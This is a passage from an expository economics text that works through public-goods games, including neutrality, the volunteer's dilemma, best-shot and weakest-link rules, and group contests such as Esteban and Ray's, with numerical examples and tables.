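Eva is indifferent only if the benefit stops growing. Suppose the garden can use only nine hours, so the benefit is 2√G up to G = 9 and stays at 6 after that. If the gardener works eight hours and Finn none, Eva still has a reason to work the ninth. If the gardener works nine, all of Eva's choices are equally good, including none. In general, nobody contributes in equilibrium only if the outside amount a is large enough that nothing a costless member could add would raise the benefit.

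Other members can also make Eva indifferent if they contribute enough. At a cost of 0.3 an hour, Finn would be willing to work all nine hours, since the ninth is worth about 0.33 to him. Eva could then do nothing without the garden losing anything, but Finn works hard in that equilibrium.

### Neutrality

Economists usually study common funds with money in place of effort, so a contribution costs the giver whatever else the money could have bought. In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, Warr (1983) proved that if people contribute to a single public good, moving income among the contributors changes neither the total contributed nor anyone's private consumption, even if their tastes differ. This result is now known as neutrality.

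Suppose Eva and Finn have €600 each, and each one's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the size of the fund. Each then gives until the money they have left equals the fund. They give €200 each, so the fund holds €400, while the efficient size is €600. If €100 moves from Finn to Eva before they contribute, she gives €300 and he gives €100. The fund still holds €400, and each still keeps €400.

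Warr's proof starts from the balance between private and public spending. Given prices and the size of the fund, this balance determines how much each contributor spends on private goods. Adding up all the budgets gives an equation for the fund that contains total income but no individual incomes. The proof requires that everyone whose income changes is already a contributor and that nobody loses more than they were giving. It does not extend directly to two or more public goods that people fund separately.

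Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a redistribution large enough to change who contributes can increase the fund. If the redistribution leaves Eva with €900 and Finn with €300, Eva gives €450 and Finn gives nothing, and the fund is larger than before.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, their review of this literature, that a transfer can even benefit everyone when some people contribute nothing. Suppose Eva has €900, four neighbours have €300 each, and each person's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the size of the fund. Eva gives €450 and the neighbours give nothing. If each neighbour hands her €10, she puts half of the €40 into the fund, which rises to €470. Each neighbour's payoff rises from 300 × 450 = 135,000 to 290 × 470 = 136,300, and Eva gains as well. The neighbours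 would have to agree to this together, because each would rather let the other three pay.

Neutrality also determines how a government grant affects giving. Suppose again that Eva and Finn have €600 each. If the government taxes each of them €50 and puts the €100 into the fund, each gives €50 less than before and the fund stays at €400, so the grant crowds out private giving euro for euro. If the €100 comes from outside instead, each gives about €167 and the fund grows to about €433. The outside donation makes Eva and Finn richer, and they spend part of the gain on the fund and part on themselves.

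That response requires both goods to be "normal", meaning that people want more of each as they get richer. The garden with linear costs does not strictly satisfy this condition. Eva wants the garden to get four hours of work however well off she is, so an outside donation reduces her own work by the full amount donated, until she does none.

### When the equilibrium is unique

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also proved that their model has exactly one equilibrium. According to Faias and colleagues, neutrality can hold without the normality assumption, but uniqueness cannot be proved without it. This is why the uniqueness theorem does not rule out the many ways of dividing four hours between neighbours with equal linear costs.

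Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser argued that the original proof of uniqueness was incorrect, although the theorem was true. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian published a clearer proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992), though they preferred to call the old one "unduly opaque rather than wrong".

Cornes and Hartley (2007) give a simpler argument in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. For each possible size of the fund, they work out how much each member would give in an equilibrium of that size. Under normality, this amount falls as the fund grows, until it reaches zero, so the members' contributions add up to the size of the fund for at most one size. The argument for the garden with convex costs works in the same way.

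Their paper also shows that the equilibria depend heavily on whether contributions add up. In a "weakest-link" game, the public good is only as large as the smallest contribution, like a flood wall that is only as high as its lowest section. Any equal contribution by all members is then an equilibrium, from zero up to the lowest amount that any of them would choose alone. If Eva and Finn played such a game with their original linear costs, they could both give the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 1, in equilibrium. Everyone prefers the highest of these equilibria, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments do not support the idea that players reliably reach it.

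### Large groups and the pleasure of giving

Neutrality is harder to defend as a description of charity. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. In the example with money, a person gives only if their income exceeds the size of the fund. A hundred people with €600 each would contribute €594 in total, so a newcomer with €590 would give nothing. As the group grows, the fund approaches the highest income, and almost everyone below that income stops giving. Andreoni concluded that the model has "little, if any, predictive power", since it does not fit even basic facts about who gives.

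Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that people also enjoy the act of giving, a feeling economists call warm glow. In the garden, this enjoyment would work like a change in Eva's cost function. If each hour costs her 0.5 but she enjoys each extra hour less than the last, her net cost is convex, so an hour from the gardener replaces less than an hour of hers. Crowding out was also incomplete in the laboratory experiment Andreoni reported in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*.

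A warm glow, however small, also gives the member whose contribution is free a reason to contribute, even when the fund has no use for more.

### Public goods in networks

Everyone benefits from every contribution to a common fund, but in many other settings people benefit only from the contributions of those near them. The pattern of links then determines who has no need to contribute. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied a model in which each person benefits from their own contribution and those of their direct neighbours. Each additional contribution adds less benefit than the last, and the cost of contributing is linear. They found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and the rest do nothing.

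Their later survey, *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015), describes how to find these equilibria when everyone has the same costs and benefits. The method is to choose contributors so that no two are neighbours and everyone else has at least one contributor as a neighbour. Each contributor gives the amount they would choose alone, and everyone else gives nothing.

Suppose Eva's garden borders three others, which do not border one another. Each of the four owners has a benefit of 2√G, where G is the total hours worked in their own garden and those bordering it, and a cost of 0.5 per hour of their own work. In one equilibrium, Eva works four hours and her neighbours none. In another, each neighbour works four hours and Eva none. Total surplus is 14 in the first and about 12.9 in the second, so the group does better when Eva contributes, because her work benefits all four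 owners.

But small mistakes tend to lead away from the better outcome. If Eva works only 3.9 hours, each neighbour adds 0.1 to make up the difference. Eva now benefits from 0.3 hours of their work and cuts her own to 3.7, so each neighbour raises theirs to 0.3. If they keep responding in turn, Eva ends up doing nothing and the neighbours do four hours each. From there, a small mistake by Eva does not start a similar shift, because she benefits from twelve hours and needs only four.

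People specialise in this way only if a neighbour's contribution is a good enough substitute for their own. In one of the survey's examples, six people form two groups of three, and each person is linked to all three members of the other group. A person with no neighbours would give 1, and a unit from a neighbour replaces δ units of one's own. If δ is below 1/3, the only equilibrium has everyone giving 1/(1 + 3δ). If δ is above 1/3, there are two more equilibria, in which each member of one group gives 1 and the other group gives nothing.

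Links can also run in one direction, as when a town upstream cleans a river and only the towns below it benefit. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* that if such links never form a loop, there is exactly one equilibrium in which each person gives either the full amount or nothing. If each town benefits only from the one directly above it, the first town cleans, the second does not, the third does, and so on.

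A loop of three people, each of whom benefits from the one before, has no equilibrium in which some contribute fully and the rest free ride. If the first contributes, the second does not, so the third does, and the first then has no reason to contribute. In the only equilibrium, each gives half of what they would give alone. In random networks, the probability that an equilibrium with full contributors and free riders exists approaches 1 as the network grows.

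## Games in which one contribution is enough

In the network games, a person with one fully contributing neighbour has no reason to contribute. If everyone is everyone else's neighbour, the whole group needs only one contributor.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian credits Jack Hirshleifer with comparing three ways of combining contributions: the sum, the weakest link and the best shot. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Varian gives the example of a city with several defensive walls, where only the highest one matters.

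The volunteer's dilemma is a best-shot game in which each member either contributes or doesn't. Each member i receives Uᵢ if anyone volunteers, and loses Kᵢ by volunteering. Since Uᵢ is larger than Kᵢ, every member would rather do the job than see it left undone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the game in 1985 with identical members. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), he let Uᵢ and Kᵢ differ between members.

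### A cheap volunteer and an expensive one

Suppose Gita and Hugo share a landing where the light is broken, and one call to the landlord will get it repaired. A working light adds 1 to each person's utility. Making the call lowers Gita's utility by 0.01 and Hugo's by 0.5, because Hugo hates the telephone.

| Who calls | Gita's payoff | Hugo's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
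| Gita | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Hugo | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.49 |

If only Gita calls, she would lose 0.99 by not calling, and Hugo would lose 0.5 by calling as well. If only Hugo calls, he would lose 0.5 by not calling, and Gita would lose 0.01 by calling as well. Both outcomes are therefore strict equilibria, but the second is less efficient, because calling reduces Hugo's payoff by fifty times as much as it would reduce Gita's. In *Top guns may not fire*, a study of contests between groups, Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013) call equilibria like the second "perverse".

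Now suppose the call costs Gita nothing. Hugo calling and Gita resting is still an equilibrium, but in it she now gets 1 whether she calls or not. Calling is weakly dominant for her, so removing resting from her choices eliminates this perverse equilibrium and leaves the one in which she calls and Hugo rests.

The possibility of mistakes has the same effect. If calling costs Gita nothing, she strictly prefers to call whenever there is any chance that Hugo forgets. If calling costs her 0.01, she prefers to call only if that chance is above 1%. The perverse equilibrium is therefore more robust when Gita's cost is tiny than when it is zero, just as a cost of one cent made Ben strictly prefer to stay idle in the text-and-maps example.

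A small payment can remove it. If Hugo promises Gita 0.02 for calling, she gains by calling whatever he does.

### A machine that may do the job

Suppose the landlord installs a sensor that reports the fault with probability a, and Gita and Hugo don't know whether it has worked when they decide whether to call. A call makes a difference only if the sensor fails and the other person doesn't call, so it is worth at most 1 − a to the caller. That covers Hugo's cost only if a is at most 0.5, and Gita's only if a is at most 0.99.

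| Sensor's reliability (a) | Who calls in equilibrium | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Gita alone, or Hugo alone | 1 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.99 | Gita alone | 1 |
| Above 0.99 | Nobody | a |

The table leaves out equilibria in which members choose at random. In the middle range, Gita always calls, so the sensor makes no difference to the repair. It only affects Hugo, who would now rather rely on the sensor than make the call himself. Gita can no longer count on him, so the perverse equilibrium disappears. If they would otherwise have been in that equilibrium, their total payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.99.

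When a is above 0.99, Gita stops calling too. This is slightly wasteful at first, because the combined benefit of her call to the two of them exceeds its cost until a reaches 0.995. But the chance of a repair falls only from 1 to just over 0.99.

The chance of a repair can fall further when a call is barely worth making. A member whose call costs c stops calling once a, the sensor's chance of working, exceeds 1 − c. If a call costs both Gita and Hugo 0.9, a sensor that works 11% of the time stops them both from calling, and the chance of a repair falls from 1 to 0.11. In the two-worker game, too, a weak tool could cause a collapse only if worker 2's effort returned little more than it cost.

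If Gita's cost is zero, an imperfect sensor gives her no reason to rest, because her call is still worth 1 − a to her whenever Hugo doesn't call. If a = 1, her call is worth nothing whatever Hugo does, so she is indifferent between calling, not calling and tossing a coin to decide. If effort were a number from 0 to 1, she would be indifferent among all levels.

These results depend on timing. If Gita and Hugo can wait to see whether the sensor has worked, they play the original game whenever it fails. Both original equilibria are then possible at any reliability below 1.

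### Volunteering at random

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each member calls with the probability that makes the other indifferent between calling and not calling. Gita is indifferent if Hugo calls with probability 0.99, and Hugo is indifferent if Gita calls with probability 0.5. Hugo therefore calls more often than Gita, even though the call is expensive for him.

Diekmann calls this pattern "very paradoxical" and gives the example of three bystanders who see someone drowning in a lake. Only one of them can swim, yet in the mixed equilibrium the non-swimmers are more likely than the swimmer to go to the rescue. In Gita and Hugo's mixed equilibrium, Gita gets 0.99 on average and Hugo gets 0.5, no more than each could guarantee by always calling. Their total of 1.49 is lower than in either of the other equilibria.

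In this equilibrium, a sensor makes failure more likely because Gita and Hugo call less often, by more than the sensor makes up for. The chance that nobody calls and the sensor fails is 0.005/(1 − a), which rises from 0.5% without a sensor to 1% as a approaches 0.5. The equilibrium no longer exists when a is above 0.5.

With N identical members, each does not volunteer with probability (K/U)^(1/(N − 1)) in the mixed equilibrium, where K is the cost of volunteering and U is the benefit to each member if anyone volunteers. The table shows the results for K/U = 1/2.

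| Group size | Chance that a given member volunteers | Chance that anyone volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

In theory, as the group grows, both the chance that a given member volunteers and the chance that anyone does fall. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments generally confirm only the first decline. The second also depends on the cost of volunteering being fixed. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) finds that if this cost starts low enough and falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, a larger group may be more likely to complete the task.

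*On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) shows that if volunteers split the cost equally, every equilibrium in which no one randomises still has exactly one volunteer, because a second would bear half the cost and add nothing. But if the same members repeat the game forever and care enough about the future, they can sustain any number of volunteers above zero.

### Who volunteers

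Theories of equilibrium selection give less guidance here than in the two-worker game. The two calls are strategic substitutes, so there is no largest equilibrium. Talking would not settle which equilibrium is played either, because Gita and Hugo each prefer the one in which the other calls.

Diekmann discusses two theories in which the member with the lowest cost volunteers. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory uses risk dominance, which compares how much the members would lose by departing from each equilibrium. With two members, we multiply their losses. The product is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 when Gita calls and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 when Hugo does, so the theory selects Gita. If the benefits are equal, it selects the member with the lower cost, however small the difference. Thomas Schelling's theory uses focal points, which are outcomes that people expect because they stand out. Here the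 member with the lowest cost is the obvious one to act. Diekmann's experiments with pairs fitted both theories better than they fitted the mixed equilibrium.

In Myatt and Wallace's (2008) *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, players revise their choices over time and sometimes make mistakes, which can move the group from one equilibrium to another. As mistakes become rare, the long-run volunteer may be a more "reliable" player instead of the one with the lowest cost. The lower-cost players do provide the good if they also value it more.

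The order of moves can override all of this. If Gita chooses first and Hugo can see her choice, she does nothing and he calls, because he would rather lose 0.5 than go without a light. If Hugo chooses first, he does nothing and Gita calls. For computer security, Varian advises letting the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. A sensor with a reliability above 0.5 would also protect Hugo, since Gita would know he wasn't going to call.

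### When members choose how much to contribute

Varian says that in a best-shot game with simultaneous choices, only the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes. He overlooks the perverse equilibrium, which can occur even when members choose how much effort to exert, as they do in his model.

In this version of Eva and Finn's garden, only the longer of their two stints counts. If that stint lasts *G* hours, each gets a benefit of 2√*G*. Each hour of work lowers Eva's payoff by 0.5 and Finn's by 0.8. Alone, Eva would work 4 hours and Finn about 1.56. If Finn works his 1.56 hours, Eva gets a payoff of 2.5 without working. Working 4 hours would give her a benefit of 4 but a payoff of only 2, so she strictly prefers to rest.

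However, this equilibrium disappears if Finn's cost is more than twice Eva's, because he then does so little that she would rather do the job herself. It therefore also disappears if her cost falls far enough towards zero while his stays the same. Eva can improve on Finn's gardening, but Gita cannot improve on Hugo's call because a call is either made or not. This is why even a tiny cost was enough to sustain the perverse equilibrium in the telephone example.

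Cornes and Hartley give a general rule for who can be the sole contributor. Each member has a threshold, which is the amount from somebody else at which they become willing to give nothing. A member can be the sole contributor in equilibrium if the amount they would give alone is at least as large as every other member's threshold.

They also show that a gift of money can determine who contributes. In a version of their example, Eva and Finn have €600 each, and each one's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the larger contribution. Either can be the sole contributor, giving €300. If Eva contributes, her payoff is 90,000 and Finn's is 180,000.

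Suppose Eva expects this and gives Finn €300 beforehand, leaving her with €300 and him with €900. The most she would contribute alone is now €150, which is so little that he would rather contribute himself. In the only equilibrium, he contributes €450. The transfer raises her payoff to 135,000 and his to 202,500, and it settles which of them contributes.

### Rules between the sum and the best shot

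To study intermediate cases, Cornes and Hartley use a formula that, for two contributions g₁ and g₂, becomes

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, this is the sum. It approaches the best shot as ρ rises and the weakest link as ρ falls towards minus infinity. The table gives the equilibria when Eva and Finn have €600 each and each player's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by *G*.

| Output rule | Equilibrium contributions |
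|---|---|
| Weakest link | any equal amounts from €0 to €300 |
| ρ = −1 | €200 each, or nothing from either |
| ρ = 1 (sum) | €200 each |
| ρ = 1.5 | €200 each, or €300 from one and nothing from the other |
| ρ = 2 | €300 from one and nothing from the other |
| Best shot | €300 from one and nothing from the other |

When ρ is above 1, a small contribution next to a large one adds very little to *G*. At ρ = 2, if Finn gives €300, Eva's first €100 raises *G* by only €16, while going from €300 to €400 would raise it by €76. Her best reply is therefore either a substantial amount or nothing, and it drops abruptly from the first to the second as Finn gives more. Finn's best reply to Eva behaves the same way, so either of them can end up as the only contributor.

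When ρ is below 1, the first euro adds the most, so best replies change gradually. Cornes and Hartley prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium, provided people want more of both goods as they get richer. When ρ is negative, the result requires one further condition on tastes.

For negative ρ, though, their theorem covers only equilibria in which *G* is positive. *G* is zero whenever either contribution is zero, so both contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, as it was when Ana and Ben's guide needed both text and maps.

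In the example, rules close to the weakest link select the equilibrium in which both give €200, rather than the best weakest-link equilibrium, in which both give €300. Cornes and Hartley show that the amount selected in this way falls further as the group grows.

Cornes and Hartley prove that, for payoffs of the kind used in the example, the equilibria are the same as the strict equilibria under the best-shot rule once ρ is high enough. Perverse equilibria can therefore arise even in jobs where the second-best contribution has some value.

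### Best-shot contests between groups

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the best-shot rule to groups that compete for a prize, such as research alliances trying to set an industry standard. Every member of the winning group enjoys the prize, though some value it more than others. A group's effort is the highest effort among its members. In the main version of the model, a group's chance of winning is its effort divided by the sum of all the groups' efforts, and each unit of effort a member makes lowers that member's payoff by 1.

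At most one member of each group works in equilibrium. If two did, the one with the lower effort could stop without affecting the group's chances, and if their efforts were equal, either could. But it is not an equilibrium for everyone to be idle, because a tiny effort by one person would win the prize for certain. In every equilibrium, at least two groups have someone working.

The person who works may not be the one who values the prize most. Suppose two groups each have one member who values the prize at 200 and another who values it at 100.

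| Who works in each group | Effort of each worker | Payoff of each high-value member | Payoff of each low-value member |
|---|---|---|---|
| The high-value member | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The low-value member | 25 | 100 | 25 |

Both rows are equilibria. In the second row, a high-value member who worked would choose an effort of about 46 and raise the group's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. The member's payoff would then be about 84, less than the 100 from resting. In two more equilibria, the high-value member works in one group and the low-value member works in the other.

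As in the garden, the difference between members cannot be too large. With low values of 100 in both groups, the second row remains an equilibrium as long as the high values are at most 100 × (1 + √0.5)², or about 291. Proposition 2 in the paper gives the general condition but omits the square that its proof requires. As written, it would put the limit at about 171 and exclude the equilibrium in the example.

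There is always an equilibrium in which the highest-value members work, as in contests decided by the sum of efforts. This outcome gives a strong member little reason to join a group, since they do the same work as they would alone while others share the prize. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that perverse equilibria could help explain why strong firms or countries join alliances, because the weaker members may end up doing the work.

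Which equilibrium is better depends on whether the effort is useful. Total effort is 100 when the high-value members work and 50 when the low-value members do. The organiser of a research contest might want the higher total, while a government that regards lobbying as waste would prefer the lower. The model does not determine which equilibrium will occur, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave that question to future research.

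## Groups competing for a prize that is divided or public

In the contests that Chowdhury and colleagues study, every member of the winning group enjoys the whole prize, as the residents of a town do when it wins a new railway station. If the prize is money, the members have to split it, so each has less reason to work for it. One formula covers both cases. If the benefit is Y and the group has n members, each receives

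Y / n^r.

When r = 0, the benefit is public and each member receives all of Y. When r = 1, the members divide Y equally. Values in between describe a benefit that crowding reduces somewhat, such as a shared workshop. In a group of four, a member's stake is 1 if r = 0, a half if r = 0.5 and a quarter if r = 1.

### Quarter, half and whole stakes

In the two-worker game, Taitler and Ben-Porat give each worker a quarter of the output because the manager keeps half. If the workers owned the project and split the output equally, each would have a stake of a half. If both could use all of the output, as with software for their own work, each would have a stake of 1.

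Worker 2's return to full effort per unit of cost, m, is four times the stake. As before, worker 2 works fully alongside a tool worth ε units of effort only if m is at least √(1 + ε) + √ε.

| Worker 2's stake | m | Worker 2 works fully up to | Share of the job such a tool can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1 | ε = 0 | 0% |
| A half | 2 | ε = 0.56 | 75% |
| The whole | 4 | ε = 3.52 | 188% |

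With a whole stake, worker 2 keeps working even alongside a tool that produces more than they could produce unaided.

A larger stake also helps without the tool. Worker 2 is willing to be idle only if worker 1's effort is at most 1/m. This condition holds for any effort when the stake is a quarter, but only for efforts up to 0.25 when it is the whole. Even with a public benefit, it is still an equilibrium for both workers to exert no effort.

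Free-riding can also occur when the benefit is public. Suppose both workers enjoy the whole output and ε = 4. Full effort by worker 2 would add 0.94 to each worker's benefit, or 1.89 in total, at a cost of 1 to worker 2, who therefore stops working. For any value of r, a member bears the whole cost of their effort and receives only 1/n of what the group gains from it. Making the benefit public increases the group's gain but doesn't change this fraction.

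### Olson's claims about large groups and large members

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that free-riding gets worse as groups grow. In a later summary, *collective action*, Olson (2008) explains that a person who acts alone for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while in a group of a million they get a millionth. Members of a small group can also bargain, because each one's behaviour visibly affects the others. A large group needs "selective incentives", which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. Some farm organisations, for example, deduct their dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay to farmers.

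Olson also described an "exploitation of the great by the small" within groups. The member who most wants a collective good provides as much of it as suits them. Everyone else receives the same amount and has no reason to add to it, like Finn when Eva works four hours in the garden. Olson accepts that the imbalance is less extreme after allowing for differences in wealth and for private benefits, but finds that it persists, for example in military alliances.

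The argument about group size depends on how the benefit is shared. If members divide the same fixed sum in both groups, each gets a tenth of it in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. If the benefit is public, new members take nothing from the others, so a person who acts alone gains as much in the larger group as in the smaller one.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that larger groups act less often if the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly depends on that number, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few people with enough interest and means to provide the good.

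### Who works for a public prize

Suppose two towns compete for a railway station. In each town, the station is worth 200 to a hotel owner and 100 to a baker. As in the best-shot contest, each unit of lobbying costs 1, and a town's chance of winning is its share of total lobbying. But a town's lobbying is now the sum of its residents' efforts.

In equilibrium, each hotel owner puts in 50 units of effort and the bakers put in none. One more unit would then raise a town's chance by half a percentage point, which is worth 1 to the hotel owner, the same as the unit costs, but only 0.5 to the baker. Effort raises the town's chance equally whoever lobbies, so the gain cannot equal the cost for two people who value the station differently, and the baker would stay idle even if the station were worth 199 to them.

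Baik (2008), in *Contests with group-specific public-good prizes*, proves in general that only the members who value the prize most put in any effort, and that the group as a whole invests too little. The example also fits Olson's claim about large members, since the hotel owner values the station twice as much as the baker, but each ends up with a payoff of 50.

The best-shot contest has a perverse equilibrium in which the low-value members do the work, but that cannot occur here. If the bakers put in 25 each and the hotel owners put in nothing, an extra unit of effort would be worth 2 to a hotel owner and cost 1.

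If both people in a town value the station at 200, the town still puts in 50, but any division of that effort between them is an equilibrium, including 50 from one and nothing from the other. Each of these equilibria is strict, as in the gardening example when the two neighbours have equal costs. The theory therefore predicts the town's total effort but not who provides it. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, rule out equal highest valuations by assuming that one member of each group values the prize more than the other members do.

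Their paper studies a prize that some members of the group do not want, such as an airport that brings jobs to some residents and noise to others. Opponents can sabotage their own town's bid. Depending on the residents' valuations and how well sabotage works, either the keenest supporter in each town is the only active resident, or the strongest opponent in each town is.

When budgets are limited, more members contribute. If nobody can put in more than 20 units, each hotel owner gives 20 and each baker adds 5, bringing the town's total to 25, the amount the baker would have chosen alone. Baik finds that in such cases low-value members still free-ride on high-value members, not the reverse, but less than they do when budgets are unlimited.

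People may also work more than the theory predicts. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) reports an experiment in which each group had one strong and two weak players. When a group's performance depended on the sum of its members' efforts, all players, including the weak ones, put in significantly more effort than predicted.

### The same contest with other costs

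Baik's result depends on the linear cost. The table shows what happens in the station example when the cost of effort x changes.

| Cost of effort x | Hotel owner's effort | Baker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 0 |
| x²/150 | 50 | 25 |
| x + x²/200 | 36.6 | 0 |
| x, plus 10 for any effort at all | 50 or 0 | 0 or 25 |

With the cost x²/150, the baker works too, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, as in the garden example with convex costs. The hotel owner's payoff is 83 and the baker's is 46, so the hotel owner now keeps some of the advantage of valuing the station more.

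Trevisan (2020), in *Optimal prize allocations in group contests*, cites a result by Ryvkin that all members are active if costs are strictly convex. The result also requires the first bit of effort to cost almost nothing. For example, the cost x + x²/200 is strictly convex, but the first unit of effort costs about 1, more than it is worth to the baker.

The start-up cost of 10 brings back the perverse equilibrium. It resembles a concave cost because the average cost per unit of effort falls as a person does more. If the bakers in both towns are lobbying, a hotel owner who joined in would gain 8.6 before subtracting the start-up cost, so the hotel owner does not lobby.

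### When larger groups win more often

To test Olson's claim about group size, Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, model a contest between groups of different sizes. The contest works like the one for the station, but the members of a group are identical and the prize can be partly public and partly private. If the group wins, each of its N members receives

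λP + (1 − λ)M/N.

Here P is the public part of the prize, which each member enjoys in full, M is the private part, which members divide equally, and λ is the weight on the public part. A shorter working day is mostly public among the workers who campaign for it. An extra billion dollars for a health programme is private in this sense, because each recipient gets less when there are more recipients.

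The cost of effort is convex, and the result depends on how convex it is. The parameter η is the percentage by which the cost of an extra unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. It is 0 for a linear cost, 1 for a quadratic and 2 for a cubic. Esteban and Ray show that the game has exactly one equilibrium, and that a group becomes more likely to win as it grows if the public part makes up at least a fraction 1 − η of what each member receives, except that size makes no difference if the prize is wholly private and the cost is exactly quadratic.

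In terms of the formula Y/n^r, the condition for larger groups to win more often is that η exceeds r. To see why, suppose a group doubles in size and its members divide the prize equally, so that each one's reward halves. Before anyone reacts to the change in the odds, the effects are as follows:

- If η = 2, each member's effort falls to 71% of its old level, and twice as many people produce 1.41 times the old total.
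- If η = 1, each member's effort halves and the total stays the same.
- If η = 0.5, each member's effort falls to a quarter and the total halves.

With two groups, the equilibrium odds have a simple form. The larger group's chance divided by the smaller group's chance is

(n₁/n₂)^((η − r)/(1 + η)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups. The table gives the larger group's chance of winning when it has four times as many members.

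| Cost of effort | Public prize (r = 0) | Halfway (r = 0.5) | Divided prize (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Power 1.5 (η = 0.5) | 61% | 50% | 39% |
| Quadratic (η = 1) | 67% | 59% | 50% |
| Cubic (η = 2) | 72% | 67% | 61% |

When the prize is public, the larger group is never at a disadvantage, which agrees with the earlier studies that *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* summarises. In the last column, Olson's prediction holds until the cost becomes quadratic. Esteban and Ray write at one point that only a linear cost combined with a fully private prize guarantees the prediction, but by their own formula it holds over the wider range.

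How cost rises with effort can greatly change each side's chance of winning. Esteban and Ray quote Vilfredo Pareto's example of a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person. Pareto expected that person to prevail. In this model, the thousand would win about one contest in a thousand with linear costs, half with quadratic costs and ten in eleven with cubic costs.

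Olson was right, however, that individual effort falls as the group grows. This holds for every convex cost and every mix of public and private benefits. With a quadratic cost and a public prize, each member of a group four times the size of its rival exerts half as much effort as a member of the rival group. Effort never reaches zero, because Esteban and Ray assume that the marginal cost of effort is zero at zero effort.

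Winning more often does not always leave members better off. Esteban and Ray prove that a member's expected payoff rises with group size if the prize is purely public and falls if it is purely private. With cubic costs and a divided prize, the larger group is more likely to win, but each of its members would be better off in the smaller group.

Which assumption about costs is realistic depends on whether people contribute time or money. Esteban and Ray argue that time becomes more precious as people give up more of it, while a lobby that can borrow freely pays the same interest on every euro. They therefore expect broad groups to form around issues such as welfare, where poorer people contribute time, and narrow groups around tariffs and tax cuts, where richer people contribute money.

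Field evidence on group size is mixed. *Group Size and Collective Action* studied 21 villages that guard community forests in the Indian Himalayas and found that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. One likely reason is that monitoring is useful only above a minimum scale, a feature that Esteban and Ray's model leaves out.

### Unequal shares

A group can also change its members' stakes by dividing the benefit unequally. Following Olson's reasoning, it might give one member a large enough stake to do the job alone. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, show that this works only if one member's effort can easily replace another's.

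Their model has no rival group. The members are identical except for their shares, which add up to 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. The efforts combine as in Cornes and Hartley's formula with the exponent ρ, and output rises less than proportionally with the combined effort. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one member's effort replaces another's. It is infinite when efforts add up.

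The table gives the total surplus, which is output minus everyone's effort costs, for two members when output is the square root of their combined effort.

| Elasticity of substitution | Equal shares | Everything to one member |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (efforts add up) | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.265 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Ray and colleagues prove that equal shares are best for any number of members if the elasticity is 2 or less. Above 2, equal shares stop being best once the group is large enough. At an elasticity of 3, three members with a third each produce a surplus of 0.241. Giving two of them half each and the third nothing raises the surplus to 0.265, even though the third member does no work. In simulations, giving everything to one member becomes best at an elasticity between about 3 and 4.5, depending on how quickly the returns to effort diminish.

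These comparisons require choosing an equilibrium when the elasticity of substitution between efforts is 1 or less, because there is then also an equilibrium in which no one exerts effort. Ray and colleagues set that equilibrium aside. When efforts add up and two members tie for the largest share, any division of the work between them is an equilibrium, as in Baik's contest, and total surplus is the same however they divide it.

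Convex costs strengthen the case for equal shares. Suppose efforts add up, output is again the square root of their sum, and effort e costs e². Each member's effort is proportional to their share, so total effort is 0.397 however the two members divide the output. Equal shares divide that effort equally, which lowers its total cost and gives a surplus of 0.551, compared with 0.472 when one member receives all the output. This reverses the result in the first row of the table.

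If effort costs e^b with b between 1 and 2, equal shares are best up to a threshold elasticity of 2/(2 − b). The threshold is 2 for a linear cost and 4 for e^1.5, and there is no threshold for a quadratic cost. Ray and colleagues write that convexity lowers the threshold below 2, but under their formula convexity raises it, as their conclusion about equality also requires.

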